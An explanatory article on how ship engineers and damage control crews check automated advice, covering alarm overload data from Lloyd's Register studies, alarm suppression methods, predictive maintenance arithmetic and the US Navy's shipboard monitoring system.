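# Human Oversight of AI Recommendations in Ship Engineering and Damage Control

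## The people, machinery and advice involved

Human oversight of AI recommendations in ship engineering and damage control means that a ship's crew checks software's advice about machinery, electrical power, fire and flooding. Damage control is containing fire, flooding and structural damage and restoring what the ship has lost. The software ranges from a simple temperature alarm to programs that estimate when a bearing will fail or propose where a fire party should contain a fire. Many of these programs are decision aids, which diagnose a situation or recommend an action and leave the choice to a person. They usually run inside or beside a platform management system, the computer system the crew uses to monitor and control machinery, electrical power and damage control equipment.

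*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) sets out the four degrees of ship autonomy recognised by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. At the lowest degree, software automates some processes and supports the decisions of seafarers aboard. At the second, the ship is controlled remotely with seafarers still aboard. At the third, it is controlled remotely with nobody aboard, and at the fourth it operates itself. Oversight by a crew belongs mostly to the lowest degree, where somebody can go and look at the problem, an advantage that is lost by stages at the higher degrees. How useful this is depends on the time available and on whether the crew has independent evidence, meaning information about the ship that does not come through the sensors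 or model behind the advice.

### The crew of a merchant ship

Engineers do most of their monitoring from the engine control room, usually a room inside or next to the machinery space, with screens, alarm panels and the controls for engines and generators. The Hong Kong Marine Department defines it broadly as a space for controlling or monitoring a ship's main propulsion machinery. On some types of ship, a single watchkeeper monitors and controls every operational system, and the alarm system may cover 60 to 80 of them, according to an Automation.com article, *'Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry' Report Investigates Maritime Engineering Practices' Impact* (2024). The article is about a study by Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and surveys them. In that study, *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug (2024) counted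 the alarms in the automation systems of seven recently built ships and found an average of about 2,054 per ship, roughly a third of all the signals in those systems.

IMO's *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, part of the international code on seafarers' training, makes the engineer on watch the chief engineer's representative, with primary responsibility for the safe and efficient operation of machinery that affects the ship's safety. The duties include constant supervision of the propulsion plant, periodic inspection, and adequate rounds of the machinery and steering-gear spaces. Rounds provide evidence independent of the sensors, because an engineer who walks past a pump can hear a worn bearing or see a leak that no sensor measures. At the start of a watch, the relieving engineer must also check the condition of the monitoring consoles and find out which equipment the crew is running by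 hand, since a display may mean something different when the automation behind it is off.

The chief engineer heads the department, writes its standing orders and works out with the master what watch arrangements the ship needs. The engineer on watch must inform the chief engineer without delay of damage that may endanger the ship's safe operation, of any malfunction likely to make the propulsion, auxiliary machinery or monitoring systems break down, and of any emergency or doubt. But IMO adds that the engineer on watch should not hesitate to act immediately where the safety of the ship, machinery or crew requires it, so they need not wait for the chief engineer.

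The master, the ship's captain, ranks above the chief engineer and has final authority aboard over the ship's safety. The master and the deck officers work from the bridge and rely on the engineers for thrust, steering and electricity. The engineers must therefore notify the bridge immediately of a fire, and of any impending action that may slow the ship, stop its propulsion, disable its steering or alter its power supply, if possible before the change happens. This rule also matters when software recommends an action. Stopping an engine may be a sound way to save a bearing, but it could be disastrous if the ship is close to rocks, which the engineers can't see from the engine control room.

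### The naval counterparts

Warships divide the same work differently, chiefly because they expect damage. In the US Navy, the engineering officer of the watch runs the engineering watch section under the orders of the engineer officer and the commanding officer, according to *Engineering Officer of the Watch*, a naval training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The engineer officer is the nearest equivalent of a merchant ship's chief engineer. Under the U.S. Navy's *Standard Organization and Regulations Manual* (2012), this officer is responsible for propulsion, auxiliary machinery, electrical power and damage control, and reports to the commanding officer on their readiness.

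The damage control officer, called the damage control assistant in the US Navy, reports to the engineer officer and is responsible for the ship's stability, list (lean to one side) and trim (the difference in depth between bow and stern). The damage control officer also trains the repair parties, the teams who fight fires and make emergency repairs, and supervises the closing of doors, hatches and fittings to the condition the commanding officer has ordered. Merchant ships have far fewer people to fight fires and floods, and the officers who handle damage control also have other jobs.

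The commanding officer corresponds to the master but also has military command. The main propulsion assistant runs the engines under the engineer officer. Except in an emergency, the assistant needs the commanding officer's permission to have a boiler's fires lit or put out, and needs a signal or permission from the officer of the deck, who is in charge on the bridge, to turn the main engines. Naval engineers use "casualty" to mean a failure or damage to equipment or the ship, not an injured person.

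### Power, propulsion and compartments

On most large merchant ships, a diesel engine turns the propeller through a shaft, while smaller diesel engines drive generators. The generators feed a main switchboard, which distributes electricity to pumps, steering gear, control systems and lighting. The main engine also depends on the generators, because electric motors commonly drive the pumps that supply it with fuel, cooling water and lubricating oil. In a diesel-electric ship, the generators also power the motors that turn the propellers, so losing every generator leaves the ship without propulsion. Many warships use gas turbines as well as diesels, and some have nuclear reactors. A loss of main electrical power is called a blackout, and loss of propulsion and steering often follows. Ships carry an emergency generator with its own switchboard for the most important equipment, and batteries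 run some control systems until the emergency generator supplies power.

Decks and steel walls called bulkheads divide the hull into compartments to limit the spread of water and fire. The European Union's *Directive 2009/45/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) defines a watertight structure as one that stops water passing in either direction under the pressure likely when the ship is intact or damaged. *Fire Protection, Fire Detection and Fire Extinction*, a chapter of ship safety rules, calls for main vertical zones separated by thermal and structural boundaries, and for fires to be detected in the zone where they start and contained and extinguished in the space where they start. The boundaries must be thermal as well as structural because steel conducts heat, so a bulkhead that holds back flames can still ignite what is stored against its far side. Crews therefore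 cool the bulkheads and decks around a burning space, often with water. If that water collects high in the ship, its weight reduces stability, so fighting the fire can make a flooding problem worse. An adviser that models only fire or only flooding will miss this.

An unattended machinery space is one that can run safely for a period, often overnight, with no engineer in it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional requirements for periodically unattended machinery plants*, a US rule, describes such plants as self-regulating and self-monitoring, and emphasizes systems that act automatically until the crew can take over. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) already tried to ensure that removing the watchkeeper did not make the ship less safe. A Canadian rule, Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems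 in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces*, requires the level of safety that watchkeeping engineers would provide by continuous local control. The duty engineer remains on call and must be immediately available. *Boilers and Machinery* (2004), part of the United Kingdom's ship regulations, requires an engineers' alarm that is clearly audible in their accommodation, so whoever reaches the control room first can summon the others.

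The arrangement changes how an engineer can check the advice. An engineer who wakes at three in the morning and walks to the control room has not made a recent round of the machinery space. Until someone enters it, nearly everything the engineer knows about it comes from the same sensors that feed the alarms and the advice.

### From measurement to action

Responding to a machinery problem involves up to seven steps: measurement, alarm, diagnosis, prediction, recommendation, human decision and action. For example, when a diesel generator's cooling water is getting hotter, a sensor measures the temperature, and software compares the reading with a limit and raises an alarm if it is too high. Diagnosis is the search for a cause, which might be a blocked strainer, a failing pump or a faulty sensor. Prediction estimates how long the generator can keep running. Engineers call the running time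 left before a component fails its remaining useful life. A recommendation might be to start another generator, move the electrical load to it and stop the hot one. The engineer then decides what to do, and a person or an automatic system carries out the action.

On an older ship, the software takes measurements and raises alarms, and the engineer works out everything between the alarm and the action. Newer systems do more of that reasoning. Sound reasoning later in the process does not correct an early error. If a sensor reads 15 degrees too high, the diagnosis, prediction and recommendation may all follow correctly from the wrong temperature. An engineer who reviews only the reasoning will approve the recommendation. Checking the gauge mounted on the engine may reveal the error, provided that the gauge does not share the faulty sensor.

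Time limits how much of this anyone can do. Schliemann-Haug treats an alarm as a cue for a time-critical action and lays out the response as a sequence of delays: the sensor and alarm take time to indicate the problem, the operator takes time to acknowledge, diagnose and act, and the machinery takes time to respond. The gap left for the human part is the allowable operator response time. Suppose the cooling water will reach a damaging temperature 10 minutes after the fault begins. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, and the engine needs 2 minutes to start cooling after someone reduces its load, the engineer has 5 minutes:

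10 − 3 − 2 = 5

Everything must fit into those 5 minutes, including any walk to the engine. An action that begins in minute 9 comes too late even if it is correct. A decision aid can shorten the diagnosis, but reading and checking its advice also takes time, so whether it saves the engineer time overall depends on the case. Designers can also widen the gap, for example with an earlier alarm or a valve within reach of the control room.

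### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a standard way to describe how much of this work a machine does. It separates automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have a high or low level of automation independently of the others. The model refined a single ten-level scale from manual control to full automation, which Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978.

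Each stage has examples on ships. An alarm and monitoring system acquires information when it gathers temperatures, pressures and tank levels. A digital twin, a virtual model of a ship or its equipment that runs on live sensor data, analyses information when it detects wear and estimates the risk of failure. A damage control aid that recommends which bulkheads to cool works at the decision selection stage. A standby generator carries out an action when it starts and connects itself after another generator fails. This last example fits its stage a little loosely, because an automatic start includes a small decision that its designers made years earlier.

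The separation helps because "how automated is this ship?" has no single useful answer. A ship may collect thousands of readings automatically and still leave every diagnosis to the watch. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An engineer who once felt a bearing casing for heat now needs a different skill, judging whether a temperature reading is believable.

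### The software that people call AI

The label covers programs that fail in quite different ways, and a reviewer needs to know which one is giving the advice.

The simplest systems follow fixed rules. One might sound an alarm if the cooling water stays above a set temperature for ten seconds, and stop the engine if the temperature climbs further. An engineer can read such a rule, test it and see why the system acted. An expert system holds many if-then rules, which its builders took from experienced people or written procedures, and chains them together to reach a diagnosis or recommendation. It can usually list the rules it applied. It works poorly when no rule covers the situation or when two sensible rules conflict.

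In machine learning, a program adjusts a model until its outputs fit past data, such as vibration records from pumps that later failed, and then applies the model to new readings. Because nobody wrote the resulting rule, the engineer may get a probability with little explanation. The estimate can also be wrong when the ship operates in conditions that were absent from the data. The US Navy's digital twin combines machine learning with physics-based models. In *Digital Twin*, Tyer (2025) quotes Michael Robert, the twin's technical project manager, describing its output as options, probabilities and risk assessments. Tyer also reports that some people's discomfort with computer recommendations was among the project's biggest obstacles.

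Language models learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Aboard ship, a language model could search manuals, summarise an alarm log or propose a repair in ordinary sentences. The advice is easy to read, but a fluent explanation can be wrong, and it does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

Crews have worked with shipboard automation for a long time, but most of the record concerns fixed rules and expert systems. Experience with a threshold alarm may reveal a good deal about how a tired engineer responds to a warning, since the engineer is the same sort of person whatever produced it, but very little about how often a learned model will be wrong or whether its mistakes will be recognizable.

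Automation bias matters for all of them. It is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume that all is well when no warning appears, instead of checking other available evidence. Suppose a faulty sensor leads a decision aid to recommend stopping a healthy generator, and the engineer stops it without looking at the local gauge, which reads normal. Following the wrong advice is a commission error. An omission error occurs if the sensor sticks at a normal value while the generator overheats, and the engineer misses the rising reading on the local gauge because no alarm sounds.

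## How alarms reach the engineer, and why there are too many

An alarm is the simplest advice a ship's automation gives, and engineers receive more of it than of any other kind. In The Mission to Seafarers' *Lloyd's Register brings alarm management strategies to the IMO*, Asger Schliemann-Haug, the Lloyd's Register data scientist behind two recent studies of alarms, calls an alarm a request for a human response. By that definition, a signal that requires no action should not be an alarm, yet a large share of shipboard alarms require none. Each one still takes attention, so an engineer who spends the watch clearing them has less time to check anything else, including advice from a more sophisticated program.

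### From sensor to response

An alarm's set point is the limit that triggers it. If the designer puts the set point too close to the damaging value, the engineer has no time to act, and if it is too close to the normal range, ordinary variation will trigger the alarm. A delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed beyond the set point for a certain time. A deadband keeps the alarm active until the reading has come back past the set point by a certain margin. The international standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC 62682) covers delays and deadbands, along with the priorities operators use to decide which alarm to deal with first.

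The alarm then appears on a screen and sounds in the control room. The engineer acknowledges it, usually by pressing a button that stops the noise and records that someone has seen the message. Acknowledging the alarm does not fix the problem, so the engineer still has to respond, for example by opening a valve or starting a standby pump. The alarm remains active until the reading returns to normal.

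EEMUA 191, a widely used industrial guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, requires every alarm to have a defined purpose, a defined response and enough time for the operator to carry out that response. Specialists often require ten minutes for the response, according to Schliemann-Haug, and alarms that allow less than five rarely pass review. The alarm for the overheating generator described earlier, which left the engineer five minutes, would be borderline.

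Under IEC 61511, a standard for safety systems in process plants, a designer can assume that an alarm and the person who answers it reduce a risk by a factor of ten at most, unless the company completes a much more demanding assessment. The designer therefore has to assume that the human check will fail about one time in ten, even though the alarm must use a different sensor from any whose failure could start the accident.

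### One tank, many alarms

Consider a fuel tank with a low-level alarm at 30%. The ship rolls once every ten seconds and the fuel sloshes past the sensor, so the reading swings between 29.5% and 30.5% while the amount of fuel barely changes. Without a deadband, the reading drops through the set point on every roll, and each crossing starts a new alarm:

60 ÷ 10 = 6 alarms a minute, or 360 an hour

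With a deadband of two percentage points, the alarm starts at 30% and clears only when the reading rises above 32%. The reading never swings that high, so the alarm sounds once and stays on until someone adds fuel. A 15-second delay would also stop the repeated alarms, because the reading spends only about five seconds of each roll below 30%. The alarm would then first sound when the average level fell to about 29.5%, where even the top of the swing is below the set point.

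Both methods have drawbacks. A fifteen-second delay matters little for a fuel tank alarm, but it may be long enough for a loss of lubricating oil pressure to ruin a bearing. A deadband that is too wide leaves an alarm on the screen after the fault has gone.

Real tanks behave much like this one. In a paper for the 2025 congress of CIMAC, the international council on combustion engines, Schliemann-Haug and two co-authors listed the most frequent alarms on a large cruise ship. A low-level alarm on a tank that, judging by its label, holds fuel for the emergency generator sounded 28,134 times in six months, about 155 times a day. The alarm may have been correct, but after so many repetitions the engineer learns almost nothing from it. It is a nuisance alarm, meaning one that is false, repeats or requires no action.

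### How many alarms one person can handle

Industrial plants on land had this problem earlier. During a 1994 accident at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, alarms sounded every two or three seconds for hours and hindered operators trying to intervene. Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned a survey of alarm systems, the EEMUA 191 guideline followed in 1999, and the first edition of the IEC 62682 standard came out in 2014.

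EEMUA 191 includes a simple formula for the share of an operator's time that alarms take up:

share of time = alarms per minute × minutes spent on each

If an operator gets one alarm a minute and each takes 30 seconds to handle, alarms take up half the operator's time. British investigators found about that rate on the liner Queen Mary 2 before a blackout and concluded that it had most likely overwhelmed the watchkeeper.

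The 2014 edition of IEC 62682 treats an average of about 6 alarms an hour per operator as very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 as the maximum manageable. No ten-minute period should contain more than ten alarms. A higher rate is usually an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than a person can read and act on them.

News reports on ships often give a limit of 30 alarms an hour. IEC 62682 uses that number more narrowly, recommending that only about 1% of hours contain more than 30 alarms. A ship that averaged 29 an hour would be under the limit in the news reports, but its average would be more than twice the highest manageable one.

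### What Lloyd's Register found aboard ships

For the 2024 study, Schliemann-Haug's team visited 15 ships run by ten companies and questioned 65 watchkeepers (34 engineers and 31 deck officers). The team chose ships with good safety performance, reasoning that problems among the best operators would probably exist elsewhere too. It adapted a questionnaire that 96 control room operators answered for the British survey in the 1990s, so the results can be roughly compared with those from plants ashore.

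The watchkeepers said 29% of their ten most typical alarms required action, compared with 26% in the British survey. Thirteen of the 34 engineers said that in a large fault or a demanding operation they always had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them. Five said they mostly had to, and five said they never did. The engineers were less critical of the systems in normal operation, and Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes their view of usability as generally positive.

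Answers like these show how a system feels to use, but they are a poor guide to alarm rates. On one large cruise ship, the engineers estimated 22 alarms an hour, while the logs showed an average of 105. The second study, Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), therefore used the logs. It covers just over 2,000 days of logs from 11 of the same ships, with more than 40 million alarm-related events. Most of these events cannot be separate alarms, because they average around 20,000 per ship per day, several times the highest average alarm rate in the study.

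MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half the ships met the benchmark of 30 alarms an hour. The CIMAC paper, which uses the same logs, gives results for each ship and compares them with the stricter targets.

| Measure | Target in IEC 62682 (2014) | Result on the ships |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms an hour | About 6, and 12 at most | About 105 on one cruise ship; two ferries met the target |
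| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | From 21 on a product tanker to 4,691 on a cruise ship |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | 5% at most | From 12% to 90%, averaging about 39% |

The often-quoted figure of up to 2,600 alarms a day on a cruise ship is an average. One ship with a daily average of about 2,500 had peaks of around 22,500. The record of 4,691 alarms in ten minutes is nearly eight a second, too many for anyone to read, let alone act on. Cruise ships have the most alarms partly because their hotel equipment also sends alarms to the engine control room. On one cruise ship, the spa pool treatment plant alone produced 97,215 alarms in 2023.

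The two ferries show that a low average is possible on a working ship, although neither came close to the ten-minute target. The logs do not cover container ships, bulk carriers or warships, so the numbers cannot be applied directly to a navy.

On the five ships with unattended machinery spaces, at least one alarm interrupted about 63% of the rest periods between 10 pm and 6 am, ranging from 30% on the best ship to 94% on the worst. This measure is crude, since a night with one genuine alarm counts the same as a night with forty false ones. But the industrial average of six alarms an hour is too lenient for these ships, because it was meant mostly for control rooms that are always staffed and would mean 48 alarms in an eight-hour night.

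### Fixing the equipment first

Software has made alarms almost free to add. Schliemann-Haug argues that it is cheaper for a shipyard or supplier to install another alarm than to work out whether anyone needs it, and that the industry has often responded to accidents by adding more. In the process industry, a review called rationalisation removes proposed alarms that have no purpose, require no response or leave too little time to respond. IMO's 2009 *Code on Alerts and Indicators* standardises the type, location and priority category of alarms, but it includes no such review and sets no limit on how many alarms one watchkeeper may receive.

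The number of installed alarms matters less than whether someone has reviewed them. The CIMAC paper describes a factory site whose newer units had about 40% more monitored points than its older ones, but had gone through a full alarm review (rationalisation). In steady operation, the newer units averaged about one alarm every ten minutes, and the older units up to seven times as many. This is a single site, and the newer units may have been better in other ways.

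Lloyd's Register tried a cheaper remedy on a cruise ship already in service. One researcher spent seven days aboard, working with the engineers on the ten most frequent alarms. They dealt with six of them, which had accounted for 101,925 alarms over six months, about 21% of the total. The owner later dealt with the other four, which had accounted for another 121,600, about 27%.

None of this needed new technology, and some fixes were as simple as topping up a tank. In the ship's steam plant, someone had mounted two three-way valves incorrectly, so the temperature controllers were doing the opposite of what they should. Widening the alarm limits would have stopped the alarms without correcting the valves.

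The ten alarms produced almost half the total in the pilot's six months of logs, so fixing them would remove about that share. Reports that the pilot cut alarms by almost half in six months rest on this estimate, not on a comparison of the ship's totals before and after. The work also has to continue, because the most frequent alarms change. The top alarm in the pilot, from the ballast water treatment system, had not been among the top ten the previous year. On a second cruise ship, the same approach reduced alarms by 32% in the first seven days.

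This remedy is weakest against alarm floods. The ship with the most alarms in ten minutes had the lowest share from its ten most frequent sources, at 12%. In a blackout, pumps, fans and compressors all stop at once, and each can set off a properly working alarm. A blackout on the cruise ship Viking Sky produced about 1,000 alarms in ten seconds, according to the official Norwegian investigation, NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024). Replacing faulty sensors would not have prevented most of them.

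### Why crews silence alarms

If an engineer acknowledges a fluctuating alarm, it sounds again the next time the reading crosses the alarm limit. Engineers have found that they can prevent this by silencing the alarm without acknowledging it, because the system does not repeat an alarm that is still unacknowledged. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026), a news report on the second study, describes this workaround as common practice in engine rooms.

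During one cruise ship's departure, observers noticed 42 alarms, of which the watchkeeper silenced 34 as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The log for the same period listed 106 alarms. The observers missed the rest either because several sounded at once or because the watchkeeper had silenced them earlier and they could no longer sound.

Engineers have to ignore most alarms to do their job. The Maritime Executive reports that crews thought fewer than 10% of observed alarms were worth acting on. The questionnaire's figure was higher, at 29%, but it asked only about the alarms people remembered as typical. Suppose an engineer receives 105 alarms an hour, needs 30 seconds to consider each, and should act on one in ten. Considering them all takes 52.5 minutes, which leaves 7.5 minutes to deal with ten or eleven real problems.

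Noise adds to the pressure. Engineers on one ship said their system accepts only one acknowledgement at a time, so during an alarm flood two of them have to stop everything else and press buttons until it is quiet enough to think. A deck officer told the researchers, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe."

But the engineer has to choose which alarms to silence before knowing which will matter. A cooling water alarm silenced at one degree over the limit will stay silent at 15 degrees over. MarineLink reports that some crews physically bypass alarm circuits. This may be more dangerous than silencing, because a bypass can stay in place after the watch ends, and the next engineer may not know about it. IEC 62682 sets a target of zero for alarms suppressed outside an approved procedure.

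### Software that groups, ranks and suppresses alarms

Silencing and bypassing are crude ways to suppress alarms, and software can suppress them more selectively. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a guide from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), lists methods ranging from simple time delays to rules that depend on the plant's operating state. The table shows how the main kinds might work on a ship and what each can hide if it goes wrong.

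| Method | What it removes | What a mistake can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chatter filter | Repeats from a reading that hovers around its set point | An intermittent fault that is getting worse |
| Suppression by state | Low oil pressure alarms from a stopped engine | Real loss of pressure, if the software has a running engine down as stopped |
| Suppression by event | Alarms that normally follow a known event, such as a blackout | A separate fault that raises one of the same alarms |
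| Grouping | Several alarms from one system, replaced by a single line | A new fault in a group that is already in alarm |
| Ranking | Nothing, but it moves some alarms down the list | An urgent alarm with the wrong rank, below the bottom of the screen |

A wrongly suppressed alarm is harder to catch than a wrong recommendation. An engineer can question advice to stop a generator but not an alarm that never appears, so the likely result is an omission error. One safeguard is to list suppressed alarms separately, with the reason for each, and restore them automatically when the reason no longer holds, but this helps only if someone has time to open the list.

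A fire and blackout on the ferry Stena Scandica show how such software could help or harm. An alarm had indicated that the emergency generator was not supplying the emergency switchboard, but the crew took about 45 minutes to notice it among all the other alarms. Schliemann-Haug, citing the Danish investigation, writes that an experienced officer identified the problem after seeing that the backup power supplies were still discharging. By then it was too late to prevent a total loss of power.

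Software that removed the routine consequences of the blackout might have made that alarm easier to notice, but a rule that treated every electrical alarm as a consequence would have removed it too. A better rule compares what has happened with what should have happened and announces any generator or valve that has not responded. To write that rule, a designer has to know the correct sequence of events for each kind of failure on that particular ship.

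Ranking avoids the problem of missing alarms, but it requires information that many ships do not have. An alarm's urgency depends on what will happen if nobody acts, and how soon. Schliemann-Haug found that the IMO's code sorts alarms into priority categories without requiring anyone to establish how much time there is to act, so there is no sound basis for ranking two alarms in the same category. European rules for large aircraft do require designers to rank warnings and cautions within each category, and to test alerts both singly and together.

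Machine learning might fill in some of the missing information, but if a program learned priorities from engineers' past responses, it would rely on logs in which they had silenced alarms without reading them. In 2022, Nizar, Miwa and Uchida used machine learning for a narrower purpose, to identify chattering alarms and alarm floods in data from one ship, and reported that the method worked. As Schliemann-Haug points out, chattering is only one kind of nuisance alarm, and finding it in a log does not show that engineers respond better once software has removed it.

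Bouanani, Sandabad and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Challenges of an Autonomous Ship Alarm Monitoring System*, propose software that would rank alarms for engineers ashore, each watching four ships. Each alarm gets a deadline of 10, 30 or 45 minutes according to its risk, or three minutes if its type is unknown. The software puts the earliest deadline first and passes alarms to a more senior engineer when the assigned one is too busy. The researchers work through five scenarios on paper, and in the harder ones they assume that the engineers solve every problem. The busiest scenario has four alarms from four ships in just over 15 minutes. The quietest ship in the Lloyd's Register logs once produced 21 alarms in ten minutes, so the scenarios leave out the conditions in which engineers would most need the ranking.

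A more demanding test would replay the log of a real blackout to working engineers, with and without the software, and add a second fault that the suppression rules might hide. The important results would be how long the engineers took to find that fault and how often they missed it, which a count of removed alarms would not show.

IMO has had a performance standard for bridge alerts since 2010 but has none for the engine control room. IMO's *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 12), 19-23 January 2026* (2026) sets out a plan to write one and adopt it in 2028, and DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* (2026) traces this work to the Viking Sky investigation. IMarEST (2026), the professional institute for marine engineers, told the meeting that copying the bridge standard would be a mistake. The bridge always has someone on watch, whereas engineers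 may arrive from their cabins in the middle of a failure and have to work out which alarm came first. The institute wants the new standard to follow IEC 62682 and lists inadequate suppression rules among the faults designers should correct.

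## How predictive maintenance models produce advice, and how crews check it

Predictive maintenance software compares each reading with what a healthy machine would show under the same conditions, rather than with a fixed alarm limit, so it can warn the crew weeks before any alarm sounds. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares this approach with two older ones. Reactive maintenance means repairing a machine after it fails, and preventive maintenance means working to a schedule, such as replacing a tyre every 30,000 miles whatever its condition. A ship can use all three on different machines.

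An engineer may have weeks to investigate a predicted failure, compared with minutes to answer an alarm. That leaves plenty of time for an independent check, but the check is harder because the machine is still running and may look and sound normal.

### One compressor, from baseline to work order

An air compressor that uses seawater to cool its lubricating oil can serve as an example, with invented numbers. To establish a healthy baseline, engineers record the compressor's readings at various loads and water temperatures while they know it is in good order. They then fit a model to the records, which gives an expected reading for any combination of these conditions. This example uses a very simple model, in which the oil in a healthy compressor is 40 degrees hotter than the seawater at full load.

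The difference between the measured value and the expected one is the residual:

r = y − ŷ

The residual is y − ŷ, where y is the measured value and ŷ is the value the model predicts. Suppose the oil is at 62°C. In the North Sea, with seawater at 10°C, the model predicts 50°C, so the residual is +12°C, which suggests a fault. In the Persian Gulf, with seawater at 30°C, the model predicts 70°C, so the residual is −8°C, which suggests no fault. A fixed alarm set at 80°C would not sound in either case.

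Even a healthy machine produces small residuals, because sensors are noisy and models are simplified. The software therefore needs an anomaly threshold. One common rule raises an alert when

r > 3σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals, a measure of how widely they scattered while the machine was healthy. If σ is 3 degrees, the threshold is 9, and a residual of 12 triggers an alert.

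The number of false alerts depends on how often the software applies the rule. If healthy residuals follow a bell curve, about 0.13% exceed 3σ by chance. One reading an hour would produce about one false crossing a month, and one reading a second would produce about 117 a day. Navy officials told GAO that they had moved from hourly readings to one every second. When readings are a second apart, crossings tend to cluster, so the crew would not get 117 separate alerts, but the designer still needs a stricter rule. One option is a ten-minute delay, like the shorter delays used for alarms.

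The baseline can also be wrong. If the cooler was already partly blocked when engineers recorded it, the model treats that blockage as normal, and the alert comes late or never. After an overhaul, new parts may change the readings enough for the software to flag a healthy machine until someone updates the baseline.

An anomaly still needs a diagnosis, which means looking at several residuals together. If the cooling water leaves the cooler hotter than expected, too little water is probably flowing through it. If the water temperature is normal, there may be deposits inside the cooler, or the oil temperature sensor may be faulty. The crew can't tell a dirty cooler from a faulty sensor using these two readings alone, so they need to check the oil temperature with a thermometer held against the oil pipe.

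For a fault that grows steadily, a simple estimate of remaining useful life is

remaining useful life = (limit − present value) ÷ rate of increase

Suppose vibration at one of the compressor's bearings is 4 millimetres per second, rising by 0.2 a week, and the limit is 7:

(7 − 4) ÷ 0.2 = 15 weeks

If the records fit any rate between 0.15 and 0.3 a week, the estimate ranges from 10 to 20 weeks. Practical methods are more elaborate, but they also depend on the machine being used much as it was before. The limit of 7 is partly a judgement, since a bearing does not break as soon as it reaches that level.

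The process ends with a work order that names the part, the job and a due date. By then the range of 10 to 20 weeks may have become that single date, and the job looks like any other on the schedule. An engineer reviewing the work order should ask for the range and the readings behind it.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A model can detect most failures and still be wrong in most of its alerts, because at any moment few machines are about to fail. Take an invented fleet of 200 machines, of which 2 are about to fail. The model detects 90% of coming failures and falsely flags 5% of healthy machines:

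true alerts = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alerts = 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

share of alerts that are right = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9) = about 15%

The vendor could truthfully advertise 90% detection, yet about 17 of every 20 alerts would send an engineer to a healthy machine. Catching every failure would raise the share of alerts that identify real faults only from about 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alert rate from 5% to 1%, with detection still at 90%, would raise it to 48%.

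A human check can do even more if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the engineers test each flagged machine, and the test confirms 90% of the real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. They would confirm 1.62 real faults and about 0.5 false alarms, so about 77% of the confirmed alerts would be right. If they instead looked at the same sensor reading on another screen, they would confirm nearly every alert, and the share that were right would stay at 15%.

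The same arithmetic helps in judging commercial claims. One airline told GAO that its predictive maintenance prompts are valid more than 95% of the time. To reach 95% in the invented fleet, the model could falsely flag only about one healthy machine in 2,000. The airline's model may be that good, its parts may fail more often than the invented fleet's machines, or its specialists may screen the alerts before mechanics see them. The airline may also count a prompt as valid if the part shows any wear, a much easier test than whether the part would soon have failed.

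### The US Navy's shipboard system

The US Navy has monitored machinery with software since the 1990s, when it introduced the Integrated Condition Assessment System. In 2019 it began replacing that system with Enterprise Remote Monitoring, according to the Navy's own account, *NSWCPD Engineers Spearheading Condition Based Maintenance (CBM) Program for U.S. Navy* (Ell, 2023). The newer system analyzes data from the ship's machinery controls using statistical methods, logical rules and machine learning models. Some of these models predict healthy performance from past operating data and flag departures from it, much as in the compressor example. Recommended jobs go straight into the software that schedules the ship's maintenance.

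Version 4, which the Navy developed with the Texas company Fathom5, divides the software into small, separate services. Outside companies can supply algorithms for particular machines without revealing how the algorithms work. This lets the Navy choose the best model for each machine, but it may leave the crew with less to examine. Babick, a retired naval officer who now works for a company that sells AI for use at sea, argues in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that watchstanders need to see the historical pattern behind a recommendation and how confident the model is. An algorithm could still display the readings and its confidence without revealing how it works, if the Navy's contracts require it.

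The destroyer USS Fitzgerald was the first warship to deploy with version 4. Most of the details come from Fathom5's founder, Zac Staples, in TWZ's *Destroyer Has Become First U.S. Navy Ship To Deploy Artificial Intelligence System*. The software evaluated about 10,000 sensor readings a second from the ship's hull, mechanical and electrical systems. The ship's maintenance leaders checked every recommendation, and Fathom5 and the Navy's engineers in Philadelphia used their responses to adjust the models. Fathom5 updates the software four times a year.

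At that rate the system processes 864 million readings a day, so the leaders could review only what the software flagged. Ordinary rounds and inspections were therefore the main protection against omission errors. Fathom5 has also changed the rounds by giving sailors handheld devices to record gauge readings they used to write on clipboards, and these readings now feed the models. They still provide independent evidence if the sailor reads the gauge before seeing the software's predicted value.

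In Staples's main success story, the software warned that a part was deteriorating. A replacement would have taken a long time to obtain, so the crew ordered one early and collected it at the pier. Staples says the crew would not otherwise have known about the problem, and that the failure would probably have put a system out of action for a while. Staples would not name the part, and the Naval Sea Systems Command, which manages the Navy's ships, did not answer TWZ's questions by the publication's deadline. The account would be stronger if someone had examined the old part and published the findings.

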